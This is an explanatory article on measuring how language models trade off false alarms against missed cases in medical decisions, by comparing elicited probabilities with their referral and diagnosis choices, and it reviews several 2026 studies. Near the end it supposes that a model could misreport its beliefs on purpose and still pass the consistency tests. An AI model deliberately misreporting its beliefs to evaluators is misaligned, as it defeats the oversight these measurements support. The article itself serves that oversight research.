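# Measuring how language models weigh outcomes in high-stakes decisions

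## Beliefs, costs and thresholds in a decision under uncertainty

People now bring medical, financial and legal questions to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of the answers amount to decisions, such as whether to go to hospital tonight or wait to see a doctor on Thursday. Such an answer depends on the probability the model assigns to an emergency and, just as much, on how heavily it weighs each possible mistake. Those weights seldom appear in the reply. A group of researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft has spent much of 2026 trying to measure them, with tools that statisticians, physicians and economists developed for studying people. These tools all use the same simple model of a decision.

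### One referral

Suppose a man tells a language model that his chest has felt tight since dinner. The model can refer him to an emergency department or not. In decision theory, the *state* is the unknown fact, here whether he needs emergency care. The *action* is what the model recommends. The *belief* is the probability of an emergency given what he wrote. If a researcher obtains that probability by asking the model about the evidence alone, it is called an *elicited belief*. The term does not imply that the model has an inner life.

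The recommendation can be wrong in two ways. A *false positive*, or false alarm, occurs when the model refers the man to emergency care he does not need. A *false negative*, or missed case, occurs when he needs emergency care and the model tells him to stay home. A *cost function*, which some papers call a loss function, lists how bad each action is in each state.

| | Emergency | No emergency |
|---|---|---|
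| Refer | 0 | c_FP |
| Do not refer | c_FN | 0 |

Setting the cost of the better action to zero in each state doesn't change the choice, even though a hospital visit costs money when the emergency is real. Costs affect the choice only through the difference between the two actions in the same state, and subtracting the better action's cost from both leaves that difference unchanged.

Let p be the belief. Referring is a mistake only if there is no emergency, which has probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Not referring has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Referring is therefore the cheaper action when p × c_FN is larger than (1 − p) × c_FP. Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (c_FN + c_FP) > c_FP, and so the break-even threshold is

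p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

It is better to refer when the probability of an emergency is above p*, and to hold back when it is below. If a false alarm has a cost of 1 and a missed emergency a cost of 10, p* is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 percent. If the probability is 15 percent, the expected cost is 0.85 for referring and 1.5 for not referring, so the man should go. At 5 percent, the expected costs are 0.95 and 0.5, so he should stay at home.

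The threshold depends only on the *cost ratio*, c_FN divided by c_FP, so the units don't matter. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who has passed none of his first-year courses. Needless academic support costs 100 and failing to step in before he drops out costs 1,000, so the threshold is 0.091, the same as for the man with the tight chest. Reversing the costs, so that a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, raises the threshold to 0.909.

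The formula does not determine what the ratio should be. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, a study of emergency triage, that a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight may each have good reasons for a different one. Two clinicians who both put the chance of an emergency at 15 percent will disagree about the referral if one weighs misses 10:1 against false alarms and the other 3:1, because the second clinician's threshold is 25 percent. They disagree even though neither is mistaken about the patient. Hospitals settle the ratio in advance for some conditions, such as stroke and sepsis, where protocols deliberately accept many false alarms. A user can do something similar with a language model by writing the costs into the prompt, which is called *cost prompting*. Without such an instruction, the model's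 recommendations still reflect some tradeoff that nobody chose openly.

### A third option

Real advisers can also *defer*, which means passing the case to someone else, such as a human doctor. The simplest way to include deferral is to treat it as one more action with its own cost. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this for diagnosis. The model may answer "ill", "not ill" or "defer", and deferring has the same cost whether or not the patient is ill. The general rule is still to multiply each action's cost in each state by the probability of that state, add up the results for each action, and take the action with the smallest total.

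If a false positive costs 1, a false negative 5 and a deferral 0.4, the expected costs are 1 − p for "yes", 5p for "no" and 0.4 for "defer", where p is the probability that the correct answer is "yes". "No" has a lower expected cost than deferral when 5p < 0.4, or p < 0.08. "Yes" has a lower expected cost than deferral when 1 − p < 0.4, or p > 0.6. The best answer is therefore "no" when p is below 0.08, "defer" when it is between 0.08 and 0.6, and "yes" when it is above 0.6.

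Without the third option, the threshold would have been 1 in 6, about 17 percent. Deferral is the best choice over a range of probabilities just below that threshold and a much wider range above it. The size of these ranges depends heavily on the cost of deferring. At 1 in 6, "yes" and "no" both have an expected cost of 0.83. At any other probability, the better of the two has a lower expected cost, so deferral is never worthwhile if it costs more than 0.83. If deferral costs 0.05, it is the best choice everywhere between 1 and 95 percent. A model that defers almost every case may therefore seem modest about its own knowledge, but its behaviour is equally consistent with assigning a very low cost to somebody else's time.

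### Why choices alone do not reveal costs

A model's advice alone does not reveal how it weighs different errors, because different combinations of belief and weighting can produce the same advice. Suppose a model does not refer the man with the tight chest. It might believe there is a 5 percent chance of an emergency and weigh a missed emergency 10 times as heavily as an unnecessary referral, which puts its threshold for referral at 9 percent. Or it might believe the chance is 30 percent and weigh a missed emergency only twice as heavily, which puts the threshold at 33 percent. The belief is below the threshold in both cases, so the man is not referred, even though the second model is less cautious and sees a serious chance of an emergency.

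If the researcher knows the belief p, a single decision sets a limit on the cost ratio. A decision not to refer is consistent with any ratio below (1 − p)/p, which is 19 for a belief of 5 percent and about 2.3 for a belief of 30 percent. Decisions at many different beliefs can narrow the ratio to a smaller range.

Observing more of a model's decisions does not reveal its cost ratio unless its beliefs are also known. In terms of odds, p/(1 − p), the threshold rule is to refer when the odds of an emergency multiplied by the cost ratio exceed 1. Suppose a second model's odds are double those of the first in every case, and its cost ratio is half as large. The product is the same, so the two models agree on every patient, and we could not distinguish them even from a million referral decisions. Yet either the second model overestimates the danger or the first underestimates it, and they disagree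 by a factor of two about how much a missed emergency matters.

The two faults need different repairs. Yamin and colleagues point out that a triage model needs better diagnostic ability if it cannot identify an emergency, but explicit priorities if it identifies the emergency and applies the wrong tradeoff. Testing only the model's default behaviour cannot distinguish between these faults.

### What accuracy scores leave out

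Evaluations usually grade a model by its accuracy, the share of its answers that are right. Accuracy treats every error as equally bad, which implies a cost ratio of 1:1.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have real emergencies. Model A misses 5 emergencies and raises 85 false alarms, while model B misses 50 and raises 40. Each makes 90 errors, so each is 91 percent accurate. If a missed emergency counts 10 times as much as a false alarm, model A's errors add up to 135 and model B's to 540, four times as much. A model that sent nobody to hospital would be 90 percent accurate, hardly worse than either. The two models could even agree on every patient's probability of having an emergency and differ only in how high that probability must be before they send the patient to hospital.

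Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between different reasons for a wrong answer, because the final answer doesn't show them. Yamin and colleagues note in their work on training that a model may shift its belief when a prompt mentions the stakes, even though the evidence has not changed, or it may keep its belief and then take an action that does not follow from it.

Grading the probabilities separately from the decisions avoids some of this, and two properties can be graded. *Discrimination* is how well the probabilities rank true cases above the others. Suppose a model gives three emergencies probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and three harmless cases 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.55 catches two of the emergencies with no false alarms. Lowering it to 0.15 catches the third but adds one false alarm. The *ROC curve* (for receiver operating characteristic) plots the share of true cases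 caught, on the vertical axis, against the share of harmless cases flagged, on the horizontal axis, for every possible threshold. Each point on the curve corresponds to a threshold, so choosing costs means choosing a point. The area under the curve summarizes the ranking as the chance that the model gives a randomly picked emergency a higher probability than a randomly picked harmless case. The model does so in eight of the nine possible pairs here, so the area is 0.89. Random guessing would give an area of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

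McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) observed that when a diagnostic test gives a continuous reading, a doctor can choose the cutoff, and that the best cutoff depends on whether the concern is health, money or information.

The other property is *calibration*, which means, for example, that events the model gives a 30 percent probability happen about 30 percent of the time. A model can rank cases well without being well calibrated. Dividing all six probabilities above by ten would leave the ranking and the area of 0.89 unchanged. But a doctor who applies the 10:1 threshold of 1 in 11 would refer five of the six patients using the original probabilities and none using the reduced ones, the highest of which is 0.09. Anyone who plans to act on a model's probabilities with a formula therefore has to check calibration, or find a cutoff by trial on cases with known outcomes.

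Measuring the model's own tradeoff is less demanding because the researcher does not need to know which patients were ill. The researcher compares the model's decisions with the model's own probabilities, even if those probabilities are inaccurate.

### Where the ideas come from

The separation of belief from cost is much older than language models. The statistician Leonard Savage gave its standard modern statement in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954), which explains states, acts and consequences with the example of an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, throw it away, or break it into a saucer first and have a saucer to wash. Using the saucer loosely resembles deferral, because it accepts a small certain cost to avoid a large uncertain one.

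Savage wanted to find out what a person believes without asking them, so he proposed a bet. An experimenter shows someone a brown egg and a white egg and offers a dollar for naming one that proves good. The experimenter promises to replace both with sound eggs in any case, so only the dollar is at stake. If the person names the brown egg, they think it is more likely to be good. This inference requires that the guess not depend on the size of the prize, which Savage made one of his postulates. A person who bets on the brown egg for a dollar should also bet on it for a penny. Under this assumption and a few others, one can recover probabilities from choices without mixing in utilities. In a triage decision, each of the two errors has its own consequences for the patient, which the experimenter can't remove, so the choice can reflect utilities as well as probabilities.

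Savage distrusted direct questions about probability and preference. He questioned whether the probabilities people state have anything to do with their behaviour beyond how they answer questions, and he thought preferences should be inferred from decisions rather than introspection. But he accepted a middle way between observing people's behaviour and questioning them directly, which was to ask what they *would do* in a described situation. He called this a compromise between economy and rigour for empirical work. Studies that give language models written patient cases use this method. The model's probability and its decision are both text, which makes Savage's distinction between talk and action less clear, and the studies leave open whether the same model would decide the same way with a real patient.

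Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, noted that experiments had shown people often violating Savage's postulates. He argued that Savage's case for the postulates as standards of rational choice relied on assumptions those experiments had refuted. Yamin and colleagues, in their paper on revealed preferences, use expected cost as a yardstick and treat how closely a language model follows it as a question to test.

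In 1975, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the threshold formula for a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. They defined the benefit of treatment, B, as the difference it makes to a patient who has the disease, and the harm, H, as the difference it makes to a patient who does not. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), which is the formula for p* with B in place of c_FN and H in place of c_FP. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10 percent.

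Five years later, the same two authors added a third option, ordering a test, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). The doctor should withhold treatment below a lower threshold, treat at once above an upper one, and in between order the test and base the decision on its result. The deferral example has the same structure. However, the doctor can calculate the thresholds from the test's known reliability and risk, whereas the penalty for deferring is whatever someone sets.

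Some 25 years after the 1975 version of the clinical model, Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi pointed out in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* that it assumed a single possible illness with one well-defined, effective treatment. They added that people have a poor grasp of probabilities and trouble putting numbers on utilities. The reformulation by Djulbegovic and colleagues deals with a subtler problem. Doctors sometimes define a disease by the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a new blood clot, and the formula then counts the same event twice, in both the probability and the cost.

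The threshold model describes doctors' decisions fairly well. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave cases of pulmonary embolism and leukaemia to 41 people, 39 of them practising physicians. Fewer chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm fell, as a threshold rule predicts. But a version of the model that allowed for intuition and regret matched their decisions better than pure expected utility did. The small sample makes this modest evidence, but it suggests that a threshold can describe behaviour usefully without describing it exactly. A later interview study, *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease*, used the thresholds only to explain why doctors refer, without claiming when they should. Researchers use the formula in the same way when they infer a language model's costs from its referrals.

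Economists developed the method of working backwards from choices. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed inferring a consumer's preferences from what the person buys at different prices, and economists call preferences inferred this way *revealed preferences*. *Stated preferences* are the ones people report when asked. For a language model, the *implied costs* are the ones that best explain its choices given its elicited beliefs, and the *stated costs* are the ones it gives in words or numbers.

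Samuelson's scheme needed many choices by one perfectly consistent shopper. Daniel McFadden made it practical, in work from the working paper *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972) to the survey *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976). His *discrete choice models* describe decisions among a few separate options, such as which job to take or how to travel to the shops. They build on the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 idea that each option has an average appeal plus a random part, and the person takes whichever option has the highest total at the time. A better option is then chosen more often, but not always. The random part matters when fitting costs to data, because under a strict threshold rule a single stray decision would contradict every possible cost ratio.

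The multinomial logit, the most convenient of these models, keeps the odds between any two options fixed whatever else is on offer. McFadden illustrated this known weakness with an example in which subjects are evenly split between a pony and a bicycle. If they are also offered a second bicycle that differs only in colour, we would expect half of them still to choose the pony, but the model predicts that only a third will.

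Neither Samuelson nor McFadden had solved the problem of unknown beliefs. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, explained it to economists using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and gets nothing if the other refuses. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as a sign of fairness. Manski considered six kinds of proposer by combining selfish or fair-minded preferences with three beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six offer exactly half, and at least one of those four is selfish, because a selfish proposer who expects low offers to be refused will also split the money evenly.

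Economists had usually dealt with this problem by assuming that people's expectations are correct. Manski thought the assumption often wildly implausible and blamed it for a crisis of credibility in the field. A researcher studying a language model could similarly assume that the model's estimate of the risk is correct. Suppose the man's real chance of an emergency is 30 percent, but the model estimates 5 percent and does not refer him. Under that assumption, the researcher would conclude that the model gives a missed emergency less than 2.3 times the weight of an unnecessary referral. The actual ratio might be 10 to 1, with the model failing to refer him only because it misread his symptoms. Manski's remedy was to ask people for their probabilities and analyse the answers together with their choices. Despite Savage's misgivings, economists have done so in surveys since the early 1990s, on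 subjects from job loss to stock returns.

### The measurement in five steps

The procedure for language models joins these pieces together. In the version that Yamin and colleagues apply to medical diagnosis, it goes as follows.

1. Ask for beliefs. The researcher shows the model the evidence in a case and asks for the probability of the condition. The question leaves out costs and actions, so that the answer reflects the evidence alone.

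2. Record choices. In a separate conversation the model sees the same evidence and makes the decision. Keeping the two apart prevents the first answer from steering the second.

3. Fit costs. A discrete choice model finds the costs under which the recorded choices are most probable, given the elicited beliefs. Only ratios come out of this, such as c_FN to c_FP. The researcher then works out the best action in each case under the fitted costs and counts how often the model took it. That share is the *consistency score*, and a low one means that no single set of costs describes the behaviour well.

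4. Ask for stated costs. The researcher asks the model which costs it would apply, once for the task in general and again with a particular patient in view.

5. Compare. If the stated costs match the implied ones, the model has given a *faithful self-report*, an account of its decision rule that agrees with the rule its choices follow. If they differ, the implied costs are usually the better guide to what it will recommend for the next patient, provided that the consistency score is high and that the probabilities from the first step are the ones the model acts on.

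## Asking a model for its probabilities and testing whether its actions follow them

A language model will give a probability for almost anything if asked. But that probability may be unrelated to the model's decisions, because the model gives each in response to a different request. If they are unrelated, any weights on outcomes fitted to them are meaningless. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) worked out what can be checked using only the reported probabilities, the decisions and the true diagnoses, and ran those checks on four models.

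### Collecting the two answers

The researchers describe a patient in one sentence, for example a man aged 50 to 69 with a particular abnormality on his heart trace, and ask the model how probable it is that he has moderate or worse structural heart disease. The model must reply with two lines, one with a number for "No" and one with a number for "Yes".

To get the model's decision, the researchers give it the same description and ask whether it can decide about this patient, and what it would decide if it had to. They code the decision as "ill", "not ill" or "defer" based on the two replies.

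Researchers ask each question in a new conversation, where the model has no trace of earlier questions. This avoids a problem in experiments on people, where asking about someone's beliefs can change what they do next. It also lets researchers repeat a question to see how often the model gives each answer. Repetition is necessary because models generate text with some randomness, so a model may answer "ill" for a patient in one conversation and "defer" for the same patient in the next.

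*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that probabilities collected across different conversations frequently break basic rules, such as that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to one. Stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue. When a model reports its probabilities in one conversation and makes a decision in another, some of the mismatch may therefore come from the separation itself. Still, asking both questions in one conversation seems worse, because the first answer could influence the second.

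Economists usually encourage honest reports by paying for accuracy, which works because people want money. It is hard to say what incentive would work for a model, so Yamin and colleagues looked for conditions that should hold whatever the model's goals are.

### Two conditions, in words

The first condition is *sufficiency*. If the reported probability is the belief behind the decision, it should reflect everything the model picked up about the patient's diagnosis that affects the decision. Once we know the reported probability, also knowing the decision should not help us predict whether the patient is ill.

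Suppose a model reports a 30 percent probability of illness for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them turn out to be ill, so its reports are perfectly calibrated. It diagnoses 40 of the patients as ill, and 20 of those are. Of the 60 it diagnoses as not ill, 10 are ill. If the reported probability included all the information about illness that the model used in its diagnoses, illness would be equally common in both groups. Because it isn't, the model must have used information about the patients that its reports left out.

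The second condition is that the report should guide action, meaning that the model's choices should shift in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises. Sufficiency doesn't require this. A model that reported random numbers and chose at random would satisfy sufficiency, because its choices would contain no information about the patient.

### The formal version

Yamin and colleagues used as their standard the *perturbed utility maximizer*, which economists developed to describe people who choose sensibly but not perfectly. It is looser than exact expected-cost minimization, which would be too strict for choices that are partly random.

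Let θ be 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, let p be the belief that θ is 1, and let u(a, θ) be the value of action a in that state, with costs counting as negative values. The expected value of an action is

U_a(p) = p × u(a, 1) + (1 − p) × u(a, 0).

A strict maximizer always takes the action with the highest U_a. A perturbed maximizer chooses a probability q_a for each action, so as to maximize

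Σ_a q_a × U_a(p) − C(q),

where C is a strictly convex penalty on the whole set of choice probabilities. The penalty can keep the choices from being all-or-nothing. A common version, the negative entropy, produces the logit model from McFadden's work. Take the man with the tight chest and a cost ratio of 10:1. At a belief of 15 percent, the expected costs were 0.85 for referring him and 1.5 for not referring him. A logit chooser with no extra scaling refers him 66 percent of the time. At 5 percent, where staying home is the better option, it still refers him 39 percent of the time. Another version of C measures the distance from some default behaviour, which resembles how developers train chatbots to give better answers without straying far from an earlier model.

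In this definition, u may depend on the action and the state but not on the patient's description. Without this restriction, every pattern of behaviour would qualify, since any of them could be explained as a preference for, say, calling 60-year-old men ill. But a doctor who regards a missed diagnosis as worse in a young patient has values that do depend on the description. She could fail the sufficiency test while reporting her beliefs honestly, if age also predicts illness beyond what her stated probabilities capture. Yamin and colleagues accept this on the grounds that no outside observer could tell such preferences from beliefs.

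For any perturbed maximizer, sufficiency follows in two steps. The description of the patient affects the choice probabilities only through p. Once p is fixed, all that remains is a random draw, and a random draw contains no information about the diagnosis. In symbols,

Pr(a | p, θ) = Pr(a | p),

which statisticians call *conditional independence*. The same argument covers choosers who overweight small probabilities or dislike losses more than they like gains, as long as those habits operate on the belief alone.

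The second condition is formally called *cyclic monotonicity*. It applies to any list of beliefs arranged in a circle, each with its own pattern of choices. For a perturbed maximizer, moving every pattern to the next belief in the circle cannot raise the total expected value. Each pattern was already the best one for its own belief once the penalty is counted, and the total penalty stays the same because the move only rearranges the patterns.

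When the state is simply ill or not ill, the condition becomes easier to use. Let d_a = u(a, 1) − u(a, 0), which is how much better action a is for an ill patient than for a healthy one. Then the average

m(p) = Σ_a q_a(p) × d_a

must never fall as p rises. For a strictly convex penalty, it must rise whenever the choice probabilities change.

Yamin and colleagues then proved that if the reports and decisions violate either condition, no perturbed maximizer, whatever its values, could hold the reported beliefs and make those decisions. If they satisfy both, such a maximizer exists, and it would generate the same joint pattern of reports, decisions and diagnoses as the model. (This second result requires only that the penalty be convex, which allows ties.) So if a model satisfies both conditions, further analysis of the same data cannot show that its decisions don't follow its reported beliefs,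 unless the researcher adds an assumption about the model's values or gathers another kind of evidence.

### The monotonicity test on a small example

The researcher doesn't know the values d_a, so they search for any set that works. They sort the model's reported probabilities into bins from low to high and compute how often the model took each action in each bin. Here is an invented example with three bins.

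| Typical reported probability | Not ill | Defer | Ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Deferral becomes more common and then less common, which is reasonable, so we can't require the frequency of every action to move in one direction. Instead, we set d to 0 for "not ill", 1 for "ill" and some number t between 0 and 1 for "defer". The average m is 0.2t in the lowest bin, 0.2 + 0.5t in the middle one and 0.7 + 0.2t in the highest. It rises by 0.2 + 0.3t at the first step and by 0.5 − 0.3t at the second. A larger t makes the first rise larger and the second smaller, and both are 0.35 at t = 0.5.

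The test statistic, γ, is the smallest rise between neighbouring bins under the most favourable values. Here it is 0.35. A positive γ means the choices are strictly monotone, zero means they are only weakly monotone, and a negative γ means there is a fall between some pair of neighbouring bins under every possible set of values. For example, if a model has only two actions and refers 10, 60 and then 40 percent of patients as its reported probability rises, its γ is −0.2.

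This test is easy to pass. With three bins and three actions, some set of values will fit nearly any table of shares. More bins make the test harder to pass, and the study used five. The search also allows values that favor answering "not ill" when the patient is ill, so a model that said "not ill" more often as its reported probability of illness rose would pass too.

### Results in four medical domains

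Yamin and colleagues tested models in four domains. Two use patient data, one from heart records at Columbia University Medical Center and the other from a US telephone survey that asked about diabetes. The other two, fever and infant crying, use probability networks that a pediatrician built. The four models were GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. For each of the 16 pairs of model and domain, the researchers used 200 cases with five repetitions.

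All 16 pairs failed the sufficiency test. The researchers estimated how much the decision reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis when the reported probability is already known. In every pair, the estimate's 95 percent confidence interval was entirely above zero.

To judge the size of the failure, the researchers trained one random forest, a standard prediction method, to predict the diagnosis from the reported probability alone, and another to predict it from both the probability and the decision. They then compared the squared errors on cases held back from training. Adding the decision cut the error by about 5 percent on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, 6 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15 percent for Llama. The cut would be about 13 percent in the example of 100 patients, where illness was three times as common in one group as in the other.

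The gain varied a lot across the 16 pairs. It was reliably positive in 8, including all four for heart disease, and not clearly different from zero in 7. In the remaining pair, DeepSeek-R1 on infant crying, adding the decision made the predictions slightly worse. For Llama on diabetes, the gain was somewhere between 21 and 39 percent. The forest comparison is probably the better guide to how much adding the decision matters. It kept all five repetitions of a case together, so the forest was never tested on a patient from its training data, and the paper describes that precaution only for the forest.

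Poor calibration doesn't explain the failures. The researchers recalibrated the reports with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from reported probabilities to actual frequencies, and all 16 pairs still failed. This is expected, because relabelling every "30 percent" as "20 percent" leaves the same patients grouped together, and the decisions still differ within the group. A step function can also merge different reports into one, which discards information and may be why the estimated dependence often grew, in one case from 0.08 to 0.33.

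Noise is a more plausible explanation. Suppose a model's decisions follow a steady underlying estimate, but the probability it states varies by ten points from one conversation to the next. The decision then contains information about that estimate that the stated probability lacks, so the model fails the sufficiency test without concealing anything. Stated probabilities do vary by about that much. When the researchers repeated the same question about the same patient, the standard deviation of each model's answers averaged between 0.09 and 0.11.

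The monotonicity results were better. Nine of the 16 pairs had a γ reliably above zero, and six more, including all four for diabetes, were consistent with weak monotonicity. Only Llama on fever violated even the weak form, with a γ of −0.011. A pair can do well on one test and poorly on the other. Llama on infant crying had both the largest γ, 0.266, and the largest failure of sufficiency. Its choices moved strongly with its reported probabilities, but those probabilities left out a good deal of what the choices revealed.

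### Rewording the question and checking the arithmetic

A belief about a patient should not depend on why someone asks for it, just as the choice of which way to bet in Savage's egg example should not depend on the prize. Yamin and colleagues tested a mild version of this requirement by telling the models that they would be scored by squared error. Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that an honest report gets the best expected score. Someone who believes the probability is 30 percent and reports r has an expected squared error of 0.3 × (1 − r)² + 0.7 × r², which is smallest at r = 0.3. An honest forecaster therefore has no reason to change their report after learning how it will be scored.

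For three of the models it changed little. Their answers under the two prompts typically differed by 0.07 to 0.11, about as much as their answers to a single prompt varied anyway. Llama's differed by 0.22. On diabetes the difference was 0.25, although Llama's repeated answers to the original question varied by only 0.04. A steady answer to one wording is thus weak evidence of a steady belief. (Prompts that add stakes to the decision, rather than a score for the forecast, can move beliefs too.)

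The researchers also checked whether the probabilities fit together. Suppose a model gives a patient a 40 percent chance of heart disease before anyone has mentioned the heart trace. It also puts the chance of an abnormal trace at 30 percent, the chance of disease given an abnormal trace at 70 percent, and the chance of disease given a normal one at 20 percent. By the law of iterated expectation, the first estimate should equal the average of the last two, weighted by the chance of each trace result. That average is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 35 percent, which is 5 points below the model's first estimate.

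The models' errors of this kind were typically much larger than those of a random forest trained on the true probabilities, and no model was consistently the best. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily keep these errors small. This can happen because acting faithfully on beliefs doesn't require the beliefs to be consistent with each other, as is also true of people. When inferring costs, it matters more that the probabilities agree with the decisions than that they agree with each other.

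### Bets, searches and arguments

Other researchers have compared confidence with action more directly, by giving a model tasks in which its confidence roughly determines what it should do. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on three such tasks.

In the betting task, the model first gave its probability for a future event. In a separate prompt, it saw a market's probability and bet up to $100. A model that gives an event a 55 percent chance should bet on it if the market's probability is 45 percent. In a warm-up with a fair coin that the market priced at 25 or 75 percent, six of the seven models picked the right side every time. The models did much worse on 366 real forecasting questions. No model bet in the direction of its own forecast more than 79 percent of the time under any version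 of the task, and the GPT models often bet against their forecasts in a majority of cases. Each model mostly chose the same sides when the payoff formula changed, so the bets weren't random.

Ordinary deference to the market can't explain a bet that goes against the model's original estimate. The model might sensibly have changed its estimate after seeing the market price, but an estimate that moves only part of the way towards the price stays on the same side of it and so implies the same bet.

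In the second task, the model answered trivia questions and could call a search tool. It was told that the tool would give correct answers and to use the tool only when unsure. Pal and colleagues let the model decide how unsure it had to be before searching. They sorted its answers by confidence and measured, on a scale from −1 to +1, whether it searched less often as its confidence rose, which is similar to the monotonicity test. Most scores were positive but well below 1, and a few were near zero. In the third task, a user told the model that its answer was wrong, and the researchers measured whether it defended confident answers more often than doubtful ones. GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44.

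Calibration predicted consistency poorly. The correlation between them averaged only 0.17 across the experiments, compared with 0.51 between accuracy and consistency. Both figures are rough because each is based on seven models at most. But the result fits the example of 100 patients, in which a perfectly calibrated model failed the sufficiency test.

It is unclear whether the fault lies in the models' behaviour or in the way researchers extract confidence, and Pal and colleagues think both explanations are plausible. They tried three methods: asking for a number, reading off the probability the model assigns to answering "true" rather than "false", and counting how many of 100 repeated answers agree. Repeated answers matched behaviour best, with an average consistency of 0.61, against 0.36 for stated numbers. But they used repeated answers only in the task with the doubting user, and only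 for the three open models, so the difference may partly be due to the task rather than the method.

A model's decisions can also fail to use information in its reported confidence, which is the reverse of what the sufficiency test detects. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models difficult questions to answer or skip. A correct answer earned one point, a skipped question earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ as high as 100. Answering is worthwhile only if confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), or 91 percent when λ is 10. The models almost never skipped a question, however large the penalty, and their reported confidence hardly changed with it. When the researchers instead applied the formula to the models' reported confidence to decide which questions to answer, every model's score improved on the hardest set of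 questions. The models were often badly overconfident, but their reported confidence still contained useful information that their decisions made little use of. Like Pal and colleagues, Wang and colleagues concede that the reported confidence may not be the one the model acts on.

### Inferring one belief from many answers

If a single report is noisy, one remedy is to collect several. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings. The settings were screening for kidney disease, predicting the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify a secret killer among them. Three questions asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. Wilder also co-wrote the February paper on the two tests.

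The statistical model assumes that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, underlies all 16 answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision, the log-odds of "yes" are α + β × log(z/(1 − z)), with β positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. The test is whether z, inferred from some of the answers, predicts the others. For highly capable language models, the predictions put pairs of held-out answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time, and adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. Weaker language models were much less predictable.

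For the best models, the plain probability question alone recovered over 90 percent of the predictive performance (measured above chance) that all the other answers together provided. This is the strongest evidence so far for the first step of the procedure, because one question captures most of what drives the decisions. For weak models, the stated probability was a much worse summary.

Smolin and Wilder also repeated the sufficiency test with z in place of a single report, and the violations were small for highly capable models, below 5 percent on their scale. Their scale differs from the random forest's, and several of their models are newer, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from averaging out noise and how much from better models. Capability seems to matter more here than in the results of Pal and colleagues, whose models were older. The betting format may explain part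 of that difference, because weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the same choice was framed as a bet.

Some of the noise comes from the reasoning that models write before they answer. Smolin and Wilder had two models produce five pieces of reasoning about each case, then sampled five probabilities from each piece. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case. A model that reasons afresh in two conversations may therefore reach two different estimates, state one and act on the other. Reported probabilities generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning. Researchers who keep the conversations separate can reduce the problem by averaging over repetitions, but the average measures the model's typical belief about a patient, which may differ from the belief behind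 a particular decision.

### What passing the tests cannot prove

A pass means that, on the cases tested, the data look the same as they would if some near-rational decision-maker held the belief the model reports. Yamin and colleagues state that this does not prove the model holds that belief. A sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport on purpose and still pass.

Even simple misreporting can pass both tests. Suppose a model always reports half its true odds. Each belief still has its own report, so the reports lose no information and the model passes the sufficiency test. Higher beliefs still produce higher reports, so it also passes the monotonicity test. But halving the odds doubles the cost ratio needed to explain the same decisions, so a researcher who trusts the reports will mistake a ratio of 10:1 for 20:1.

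Another test can expose some distortions of this sort. Smolin and Wilder told models to act whenever the probability exceeded a given figure, such as 20 percent, and estimated the reported probability at which each model actually began to act. Of the three models they present in detail, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the stated figure. The test would detect a model that halved its odds only when reporting them, because that model would begin to act at the wrong reported probability. It would not detect a distortion if the model also used the distorted probability when deciding whether the instructed figure had been exceeded.

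## Inferring a cost function from a model's choices

Researchers can use a model's probabilities and decisions for the same patients to look for the costs that would best explain those decisions. Yamin and colleagues did this in their May 2026 paper on revealed preferences, using the four models and four medical domains from their February study of beliefs. The fitting takes minutes on an ordinary computer. It is harder to know how far to trust the result, because a model can score very well even when its decisions show almost nothing about how it weighs one error against another.

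### The cases and the decision prompt

As in the February study, each case is a short description of a patient followed by a question about one condition. Some questions are about structural heart disease. The others are whether a survey respondent has diabetes or prediabetes, whether a child's temperature counts as a fever, and whether a crying infant has colic.

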